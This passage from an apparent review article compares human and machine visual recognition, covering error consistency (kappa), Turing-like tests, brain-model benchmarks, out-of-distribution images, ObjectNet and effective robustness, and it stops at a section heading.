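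Even with unlimited time, participants couldn't zoom in on the pictures, which were shown at a fixed size of at most 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. This may help explain the low accuracy on questions from V\*, a test that asks about small details in large photographs. Its makers reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured only 60.6% in their easiest condition. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats.

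Which viewing time is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. A brief view followed by a mask makes sense for comparing a network with the first forward sweep of human vision, but little sense for deciding whether a machine could take over a job from people who can look as long as they need. A very short view also handicaps people less than one might expect. Klein reports in *Error Consistency between Humans and Machines as a function of presentation duration* that people who saw images for 16.6 milliseconds still scored far above chance when choosing among eight options.

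Researchers can also vary the viewing time. MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy* describes a study in which people saw images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. The study measured each image's difficulty by the shortest time people needed to recognise it.

### Inflated standards and non-human strategies

Matching the conditions does not help if the researcher starts with the wrong idea of what people can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often score machines against an inflated picture of human ability. This bias, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation, combines defining an ability by the particular way humans show it with overrating how well humans do. In animal research, for example, some studies tested human children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then treated the results as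 comparable.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, a 2019 draft by Buckner, disputes the complaint that networks need millions of examples while a child can learn from one. Buckner argues that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives tens of thousands of examples, because the infant sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays such experiences during sleep. This estimate is loose. At 12 images a second, which Buckner gives as roughly the frame rate of human vision, ten minutes yields 7,200 views, so the rest must come from replay or from counting even briefer exposures. Seeing one toy 7,200 times also surely teaches less about toys in general than seeing photographs of 7,200 different toys. Still, Buckner is right that one encounter is much more than one example, and that comparing six examples with a million leaves out most of what people have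 learned beforehand.

Buckner aims to remove bad arguments that networks and human minds are not deeply alike, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are. The ImageNet annotator with the 12.0% error rate illustrates the general warning.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two related mistakes in testing language models, both of which can also occur in tests with images. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. In one study, people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

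The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to treat any strategy that differs from the human one as a lack of real ability. A strategy should instead be judged by whether it works on new cases. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model with a general method for adding can add, even if no person adds that way, but a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it would fail on a sum that isn't in the table.

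By this standard, the ResNet-50's failure when the lines changed colour counts against it in the loop experiment, but its strange method does not. A network with an equally strange method would be able to detect loops if the method worked for lines of every colour and thickness. It might still be useless to a neuroscientist who wants a model of human vision, because such a model has to use the same method as humans.

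### When an allowance is testable

Allowances can excuse any failure. When a machine does badly, someone can blame the labels, the training data or the wording of the question, and when people do badly, a defender of human superiority can blame the viewing time or screen size. Firestone concedes that another test might reveal a grasp of "same" and "different" in the networks that failed, just as the chimpanzee Nim might have learned grammar from better lessons. Each allowance that fails to improve performance makes it less likely that another will, but none rules it out.

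Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions for a genuine excuse for a low score. The supposed obstacle must actually lower the score, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. An experiment can settle the first condition, but the second depends on how the ability is defined. In their example, language models did well on letter-pattern puzzles but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models do badly. More test results won't end this disagreement unless both sides agree on whether counting is part of the ability.

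Researchers can test an allowance if it specifies a particular limit and implies what will happen when they remove that limit or impose it on the other side. The allowance is more convincing if its defenders also say beforehand which result would count against it. In the case studies, one allowance failed its test and another passed. The first was that a misplaced dividing line had caused the ResNet-50's errors with loops, but moving the line did not restore its accuracy. The second was that the networks that failed at same-different problems were merely too small, and a larger network without feedback did solve them.

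Extra training needs particular care because it can create an ability instead of revealing one. The experimenters had not taught the infants who stared at floating objects about gravity, but Funke and colleagues trained their network on thousands of same-different images. The network's success shows that a network of that design can learn the task, but it is no evidence that one trained only on photographs already has the ability.

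If people do better than networks only because they have longer to look, they should make the same kinds of error as networks when they get only a brief glimpse. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) makes a similar prediction for tasks such as counting objects or finding one item among many, but doesn't test it on people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports such a test for another task and finds that even when people had little time to look, their pattern of errors differed from that of networks without feedback. Viewing time therefore can't fully account for the difference between people and networks on those images.

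## Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same images, beyond the overlap their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it to vision research in *Beyond accuracy*. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between people who fill in the same questionnaire or rate the same cases.

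### How error consistency works

The calculation ignores what an observer answered and records only whether the answer was right. Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

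κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person names 90 of 100 images correctly and a network names 80, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Person wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two observers are both right on 76 of the 100 images and both wrong on 6, so observed agreement is 0.82. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about two images, and expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. κ is therefore (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

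A κ of 0 means that the observers' errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images. A negative κ means that they share fewer errors than they would by chance. In the invented example of cars and boats, κ is −0.25 for the person and Network A, and 1 for the person and Network B.

The person and the network in the table cannot reach a κ of 1, because the network makes ten more errors than the person. Their κ would be highest if the network failed on all ten images the person got wrong and on ten others. They would then agree on 90 images, and κ would be (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit depends on how much the two accuracies differ, and that only observers with equal accuracies can reach every value from −1 to 1.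 An observer who never errs has a κ of 0 with anyone who sometimes does.

Klein and colleagues also give κ a more intuitive meaning by supposing that one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of images and performs independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. If they don't, the share depends on who copies whom. In the example above, κ would be 0.31 if the network copied 44% of the person's results or if the person copied 25% of the network's. This ambiguity disappears when the observer being copied is right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues advise researchers who compare several networks with people to choose images that people get right about half the time.

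### What the measurements found

In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people and 16 convolutional networks sorted three kinds of unusual picture into 16 categories. The pictures were line drawings, black silhouettes, and photographs repainted with the surface texture of a different object. On the 1,280 repainted photographs, average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. Newer networks had not improved on older ones, since AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080.

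The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections. Its developers had presented it as the best available model of the brain's object-recognition pathway, partly because it predicted the activity of neurons well. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ordinary ResNet-50, so adding feedback had done little to change which images the network got wrong.

Networks agreed with one another more than people did in all three experiments, even when their designs differed. This limits what engineers can gain by combining several networks, as the 2015 record-holders on ImageNet did, because combining helps most when the networks fail on different images. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or repainted photographs.

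Unequal accuracy partly explains why people's errors match those of networks less than those of other people. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores could reach a κ of at most about 0.56, whereas two people who each scored 75% could reach 1. Klein and colleagues point out that people are usually closer in accuracy to one another than to networks, so we should expect a higher κ between people for that reason alone.

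Chance is another problem, because a few images can change κ considerably. Klein and colleagues estimated its effect by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the original data, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculated κ, and repeated this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the original figure could have varied by chance. With 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide in their simulations, roughly as large as the usual gap between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. The line-drawing and silhouette experiments had only 160 images each.

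They then reanalysed the data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which had found that the gap in error consistency persisted on distorted images even though the best networks had overtaken people in accuracy on most of them. In the reanalysis, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people. The ranking of the 52 networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broad order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 between the original and resampled rankings. But on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to primate vision, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second in error consistency. A small difference in κ is therefore poor evidence that one network makes more human-like errors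 than another.

### Which object is mistaken for which

κ also discards information. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, κ counts this as agreement, because both are wrong. Researchers can recover the lost information from a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each possible answer. It shows whether an observer mistakes cats for dogs, and also whether the observer mistakes dogs for cats equally often.

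People's judgements often depend on direction. For example, they find a robin more similar to a bird than a bird is to a robin. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) asked whether networks show the same kind of imbalance in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. They used about 83,000 human trials from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, the experiment with the 16 icons, together with networks' answers to the same sorts of altered photograph.

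Sixteen categories form 120 pairs, such as cat and dog. If an observer mistakes 10% of cats for dogs but 4% of dogs for cats, the pair is unbalanced by six percentage points. Breadth is the share of pairs with any imbalance, and strength is the average imbalance among those pairs.

| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 4.2 points |
| All networks together | 53.5% | 14.1 points |
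| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 50.3% | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 58.3% | 2.5 points |

People had slight imbalances across many pairs, while networks had fewer but much larger ones, as if they were giving the same few wrong answers for many different objects. These wrong answers changed with the type of distortion, so the networks were not giving one default answer whenever they failed.

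The last two rows show why a single score can mislead. Caglar and colleagues also calculated an overall measure of imbalance that combines breadth and strength. On that measure, the networks in those rows did not differ significantly from people, even though they had few imbalances and people had many. The imbalances were weak in both.

The result for strength is more secure than the result for breadth. Every person had a strength between 2.4 and 4.3 points, well below the 12.1 to 15.4 points of the standard networks and those trained on broader sets of distortions. Breadth counts even tiny imbalances, so it depends on the number of trials. It was lower for individuals than for people's pooled answers, which Caglar and colleagues attribute, based on a check they ran, to the smaller number of trials. There are also no matching human data for more than 16 categories.

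Caglar and colleagues took the networks with the most human-like error consistency (κ), including CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. After pooling the answers to each type of distortion, the researchers found that these networks had a breadth of 49.5%, compared with 92.3% for people. So even the networks that came closest to people in which images they got wrong made different kinds of mistakes.

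Caglar and colleagues also ran simulations, in which, at equal accuracy, many weak imbalances preserved more information about the true category than a few strong ones did. In the data from people and networks, however, differences in accuracy explained most of the relationship between the pattern of imbalance and this information, so the evidence for this effect comes mainly from the simulations.

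### Passing for human

Another way to compare people with machines is to test whether a judge can tell their answers apart. Alan Turing proposed such a test for conversation in 1950. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended it to three language tasks and three visual ones in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Across all six tasks, they collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

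The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025) describes three visual tasks. In the first, people and machines named the main colour of an image. In the second, they gave three single words for what they saw in an image. In the third, the researchers recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a picture or searched it for an object, and had models generate eye movements for the same pictures. A judge then saw one image with one response and decided whether the response came from a person or a machine. Half of the responses came from people and half from machines, so chance accuracy was 50%.

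| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Three objects | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 56.5% |

The judges did only slightly better than guessing. Some machines were harder to detect than average. For example, an object detector called Detectron passed for human in 49% of its trials. The researchers also had GPT-4o do all six tasks, and the judges' average accuracy ranged from 44% on the object task to 56% on eye movements.

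The eye-movement result is better evidence about the judges than about the machines. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, judges were right only 50% of the time, so they could hardly tell whether a gaze path suited the picture. They did recognise 82% of absurd paths, such as one that stayed fixed on a single random point.

Simple classifiers trained to separate human from machine responses did much better than the human judges. They recognised 90% of human responses and 72% of machine responses on the object task, and 79% and 80% on eye movements. The judges were more accurate only on colours. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the judges had received no training. But when the researchers gave a classifier only as many examples as people received in a separate experiment with feedback, it was still more accurate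 than people on objects and eye movements. The machines' responses therefore differed from people's in ways that most judges missed.

A machine can pass for human without making the same mistakes as people. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden that both people and a machine take it for a wolf. The machine is wrong, but it imitates people well. A judge, though, sees a single response and can only assess whether a person might have given it. Suppose a network mistakes one hidden dog for a wolf and people mistake a different one. All of these mistakes look human, yet the network and the people have no errors in common. A network that failed on exactly the same images as people, but called the hidden dog a teapot, would have a κ of 1, and a judge could easily tell that it was a machine.

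### What agreement is evidence of

Many neuroscientists hoped that better classifiers would automatically be better models of the brain. In the usual test, researchers record how neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, respond to a set of images. They feed the same images to a network and find the weighted combination of its internal activity that best matches each neuron's responses. They then measure how well this combination predicts the neuron's responses to new images.

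For years, networks that were more accurate at classifying images also predicted neurons' responses better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best ones explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, the best scores fell as accuracy rose.

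Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second set of neural recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural photographs. They tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels. On this test, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, neither the design nor the training data explained which networks matched better.

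Their third comparison examined which parts of an image matter for recognition. People played a game in which they highlighted the regions that would help a virtual student recognise an object. For each network, the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel influenced its decision and compared this map with people's. A network trained on adversarial perturbations matched people best, and its maps accounted for about half of the variation in theirs. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on features such as background texture.

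These results concern networks whose final training was to label ImageNet photographs, and the trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. They do not show that high accuracy must make networks less like human vision. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions people had highlighted, the match with monkeys' neurons improved significantly. Different measures of similarity can also move in different directions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* found that networks trained on more data often made errors more like people's, even as their accuracy rose.

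Bowers and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that when a network predicts brain activity or behaviour well, this is weak evidence that it processes images as people do, because many features of natural images vary together. If animals with a certain outline also tend to have a certain kind of fur, a network that relies on fur can predict the responses of a brain that relies on outline. They prefer experiments that change one feature at a time and check whether people and networks respond alike.

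The article appeared with replies from other researchers. Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not show that the others are wrong. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that understanding human vision requires models that work directly from images and a common scheme for evaluating them.

Both sides are partly right. The loop experiment showed that a network can score well on a task without using the method people are thought to use, and a good prediction score can mislead in the same way. A poor score is harder to dismiss because the fitting procedure lets researchers weight the network's activity however they like, so the decline reported by Linsley and colleagues is more informative than the earlier rise. Good scores still carry some information, though. *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits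 of Current Video Neural Networks* reports that networks that better matched monkeys' inferior temporal cortex were also more like people in how much motion helped them judge an object's position and size.

### An error that people make and networks do not

Visual illusions allow the kind of controlled experiment that Bowers and colleagues ask for, because the researcher can keep the image the same and change only what the observer saw before it. In one form of the motion aftereffect, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left after someone has watched a pattern drift to the right. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, compared its effect on people, monkeys and networks.

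Twenty-two people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while stripes drifted left or right, for 30 seconds at first and three seconds before later trials. An image containing an object then appeared for a tenth of a second, and they clicked where they thought the object's centre had been. On average, their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion, a difference of 0.33 degrees, or about 4% of the image's width. The clicks did not shift reliably up or down.

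The researchers also recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys and trained a simple decoder to estimate an object's position from their activity. When they applied the decoder to activity recorded after the drifting stripes, the estimated positions differed by 0.84 degrees between the two directions of motion, and the difference was in the same direction as in people's clicks. The monkey result is less clear than the human one because the shift after leftward motion was too small to distinguish from chance.

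An ordinary classifier cannot show the illusion because it has no memory of earlier images, so the same pixels always produce the same output. The researchers gave five such networks a crude form of memory by making their units respond more weakly after long stimulation, as the monkeys' neurons had. The decoded positions became less accurate, but the average difference between the two directions stayed below 0.002 degrees.

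Two networks that process video offered a fairer test, since their responses to later frames can depend on earlier ones. SlowFast shifted by 0.019 degrees and ConvRNN by −0.0016 degrees. Yakubovskaya and colleagues did produce a shift in ordinary networks by imposing the changes they had measured in the monkeys' neurons. This shows that the networks' features can express the illusion, but not how a network could acquire it, because the changes came from neurons that already had it.

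Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which reports the study's publication in *Current Biology*, presents the missing illusion as a shortcoming for AI meant to work alongside people. But for a robot that has to pick up a cup, an accurate estimate of the cup's position is more useful than an illusory one. And a network that reproduced the illusion would not necessarily see as people do, as the rotating snakes showed.

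The result also covers only one illusion, 40 test images and two video networks. Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026), in *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History*, report that video networks roughly approximate how recent experience affects the inferior temporal cortex's representation of duration. Video networks may therefore share some effects of recent history with the brain even if they don't reproduce the shift in position.

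## What makes an image unfamiliar, and to whom

An image is out-of-distribution for a system if images of its kind were absent or very rare in the data the system learned from. The same image can therefore be out-of-distribution for one system and ordinary for another. A crayon drawing of a dog is unfamiliar to a network that has learned only from photographs, but not to one that has also learned from thousands of children's drawings.

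### New images, same answers

Most tests with unfamiliar images are designed to create a covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the probability P(X) of encountering an image X changes, but the probability P(Y|X) that Y is the correct label for that image stays the same. For example, a network trained on daytime street photographs might be tested on photographs taken at night. Night scenes were rare in its training data, but the correct label for a bus is the same at night.

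A network's score can also fall for reasons other than unfamiliar images. If the test includes trams and the network has no label for trams, it will get every tram wrong, however well it handles unusual images. Changing the labels can also lower the score, even if the images stay the same. If new annotators changed the label of ImageNet's groom-and-gown photograph from "picket fence" to "gown", a network that had answered "picket fence" would now be marked wrong.

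The definition is harder to apply to a sketch, a blurred photograph or an upside-down chair.

Whether a sketch is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet, but at least 7.9%, or about 16 million images, of a version of LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. It is also unclear what counts as a rendition. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ask in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* whether to include tattoos, or small sketches on objects in ordinary photographs.

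Blur was a standard way to make images unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet. But Li and colleagues easily found examples of blur, noise and similar distortions in LAION, so networks trained on that dataset may already be familiar with them. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell a cat from a truck, no label is clearly correct. The blur has then changed P(Y|X) as well as P(X), and a low score is weak evidence of how well the network generalises.

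An upside-down chair looks unusual because people rarely photograph chairs that way. *Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of 3D models, notes that few people would crouch behind a television to take its picture. It rendered each object from 12 random orientations and found that image classifiers did far worse on unusual views than on standard ones. Rotation is a covariate shift only for categories that keep their label when turned over, such as chairs, and not for digits like 6, which becomes a 9.

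The chair also shows that the definition is incomplete, because it doesn't say how finely to divide images into kinds. The network was trained on many images of chairs, legs and floors, but few with them in this arrangement. As the kinds get narrower, the share of new photographs that count as out-of-distribution rises from none to all.

### Natural shifts: ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

Researchers call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified photographs, and synthetic if someone has altered them, for example by adding noise. ImageNetV2, on which networks lost 11 to 14 points, was meant to involve almost no shift. Recht and colleagues chose its 10,000 photographs from those uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's.

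The researchers concluded that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. They could restore the original scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest candidate photographs. If the drop had come from engineers tuning their networks to the original test images over the years, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their designers had had the most opportunity to tune them. Instead, the more accurate networks lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed.

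Some of that extra difficulty may have come from how the team selected the images. They relied partly on the share of online workers who agreed that an image showed its category, which is a noisy measurement. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), a later analysis corrected for the resulting bias and put the drop at 3.6 points instead of 11.7. Whatever made the new images harder for networks barely affected the five people Shankar and colleagues tested.

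Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, made their photographs unusual on purpose. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects at home, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of 50 object orientations and one of three camera angles. An animated box on the phone screen showed how to hold the object. A frying pan was therefore as likely to be photographed in the bedroom as in the kitchen. The researchers discarded about 48% of the 95,824 photographs. Many of the discarded photographs showed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. They kept 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

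Six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on those 113 categories than on ImageNet's photographs of the same things. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Its accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst orientations, and by about 15 points for both backgrounds and viewpoints. When the researchers kept only the settings on which networks did well, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. This suggests the unusual settings caused most of the drop, although choosing settings by their results would raise the score somewhat even if the differences were due to chance.

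In a preliminary test, seven people were right about 95% of the time, but they had to say which objects were present in a scene, whereas the networks had to pick out the intended one. Borji argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the networks should have received only the part of each image showing the object, instead of whole scenes that often contained several objects. Nine ObjectNet categories also match more than one ImageNet category. These problems account for only part of the drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that a substantial drop remained after Borji had allowed for problems with the labels.

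### Effective robustness

Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on unfamiliar ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the unfamiliar images, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses five. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate resistance to a shift from general accuracy. They plotted the two scores of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks against each other and fitted a curve, which gives the score one would expect on the unfamiliar images from a network with a given ordinary score. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual score and the expected one:

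effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar images − accuracy expected from the ordinary score

Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line that approximately predicts a network's ImageNetV2 score as 1.11 times its ImageNet score, minus 20.2 points. A smaller version of CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, scores 63.4% on ImageNet. The line predicts that it will score 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on ImageNetV2, but it scores 56.0%.

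| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 0.3 points |
| CLIP | 63.4% | 50.2% | 56.0% | 5.8 points |

ResNet-152 has almost no effective robustness, yet it labels more of the ImageNetV2 photographs correctly than CLIP does. It is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs correct labels. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out which training methods help with unfamiliar images, and even then it can mislead. Adversarial training gave networks an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

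Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Methods that helped with synthetic shifts often did not help with natural ones. Only training on more varied data helped with several natural shifts, though not always, and the gain was typically one or two percentage points. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, meaning that it did slightly worse on shifted images than its accuracy on the standard test would predict.

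Much larger training sets have since raised scores on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.2% for its model on the 113 shared categories and 79.0% on all 313. Another model, SigLIP 2, scored 88.0% and 78.1%. Both models choose the category whose written name best fits the image, without special training on ImageNet's categories. On the shared categories, they score about seven points below the rough human figure of 95%, compared with 66 points below for ResNet-152.

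Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. Adding the videos raised its ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2%. With so much training data, a teapot on a bed may no longer be new to the model.

### When the training set covers much of the web

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on unfamiliar images only because it has already seen very similar ones. One of their test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's categories. About 3.1% of these sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

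The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar two images are. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. This left the sketches no closer to LAION than to ImageNet, and removed 8.3 million of LAION's about 201 million images. A new CLIP trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. Based on its ordinary ImageNet score, it would be expected to reach only about 14%, so it still had about 31 points of effective robustness. On ObjectNet, the same procedure lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

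Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's success. But the procedure deleted sketches that looked like the test sketches and left millions of others. A model tested on a sketch of a dog could still have learned from sketches of cats and horses. In a 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the combined deletions for six test sets were renditions.

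This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the images preserved fine texture. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, set strictly enough that about 98% of accepted images were of the right kind. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed stray images of the wrong style from the tests. The table shows how CLIP did after training on different sets of 57 million images.

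| Training images | Correct on natural images | Correct on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. Its accuracy on renditions was still far above chance, so it had learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings. But the classifier used to filter the training data had probably missed some renditions, and these may account for part of the remaining accuracy.

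The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one, but it does much better if it has seen sketches in training. The effect was about the same size for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers expect it to hold for larger sets, though they didn't test the billions of images that current models use. Outsiders can't run such a test on a commercial model whose training images are secret.

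### Images that are unfamiliar to people

Researchers can't search everything a person has seen, as they could a network's training set. People have looked through fog and rain, watched cartoons and recognised friends by their silhouettes. When an experimenter shows a silhouette to a student and to a network trained on ImageNet, that kind of image is new only to the network.

In March 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, proposed grading images by how much they disrupt human recognition. They reused the data behind *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, in which people sorted distorted images into 16 categories, with four people for each type and strength of distortion. The score for each condition is

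score = (average on the distorted images − average on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

The averages are of the logit of each person's accuracy, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the accuracy. The logit spreads out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise bunch together. On undistorted images the average logit was 2.14, equivalent to about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If all four people scored 70% on some distortion, their average logit would be 0.85 and the score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6.

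The researchers used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with machines. Seven of the 65 distorted conditions, including sketches, the mildest blur and images turned by 90 degrees, had no significant effect on people. Turning images upside down made them significantly harder, so by this measure upside-down images are at least slightly out-of-distribution for people, while sketches are not.

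The researchers then compared people with 31 networks in the near and far groups. They measured error consistency and how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement between people on the same condition.

| Type of network | Near group | Far group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images and text, such as CLIP | More like people | More like people |
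| Convolutional | More like people | Less like people |
| Vision transformers | Less like people | More like people |

No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks resembled people more than transformers did on milder distortions, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Pooling all strengths of distortion would have hidden this reversal. The grades also helped to explain people's errors, since their confusions depended more on how difficult a condition was than on the type of distortion.

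It is less clear that the networks' design caused these differences. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet, while CLIP and its relatives were trained on web images, which include blurred and noisy pictures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training may play a role. They also grouped EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on a larger dataset, with the transformers. With only four people per condition, some conditions near a boundary could belong in the neighbouring group.

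A more basic problem is that the scale measures difficulty, not unfamiliarity. Thick fog is familiar but makes it hard to recognise a car, and most people would recognise a purple banana at once even though it is unfamiliar to them. Matching images by difficulty is a sensible way to compare errors, but it does not show that the images were new to anyone.

### Can an image be equally new to both?

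Probably no experiment could establish that an image is equally new to a person and a machine, because researchers can remove sketches from a network's training data but can't control which sketches an adult has already seen.

Inventing a strange kind of image only partly ensures that it is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues designed their distortions to be rare even on the web, and their participants had presumably seen few such pictures either. But both people and networks may have had related practice. Someone who has watched a dog run behind a fence has learned to recognise an animal from separate strips, and the web photographs used to train a network probably include dogs behind fences too. How much this helps either of them with an artificial pattern of strips is unknown.

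Using images that are equally unfamiliar to people and machines matters most when testing which generalises better, because the test must separate ability from experience. If people outperform an ImageNet network on sketches, part of their lead may come from a lifetime of looking at drawings. If a web-trained model beats people on noisy photographs, its lead may come partly from the noisy photographs in its training data.

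## Recognition of distorted images, from a human lead to a machine lead

A distortion is a controlled change to an image, such as noise or blur, that is applied at varying strengths and not tailored to any particular model. In three experiments, people and networks sorted distorted images into 16 categories. People did clearly better in 2018. By 2021 the best networks had overtaken them on most distortions, and in 2025 one network beat the best person by about 40 percentage points on one distortion. Networks had improved a great deal, but the experimenters had also changed the distortions and the viewing time, so the three results don't form a single trend.

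### The human lead in 2018

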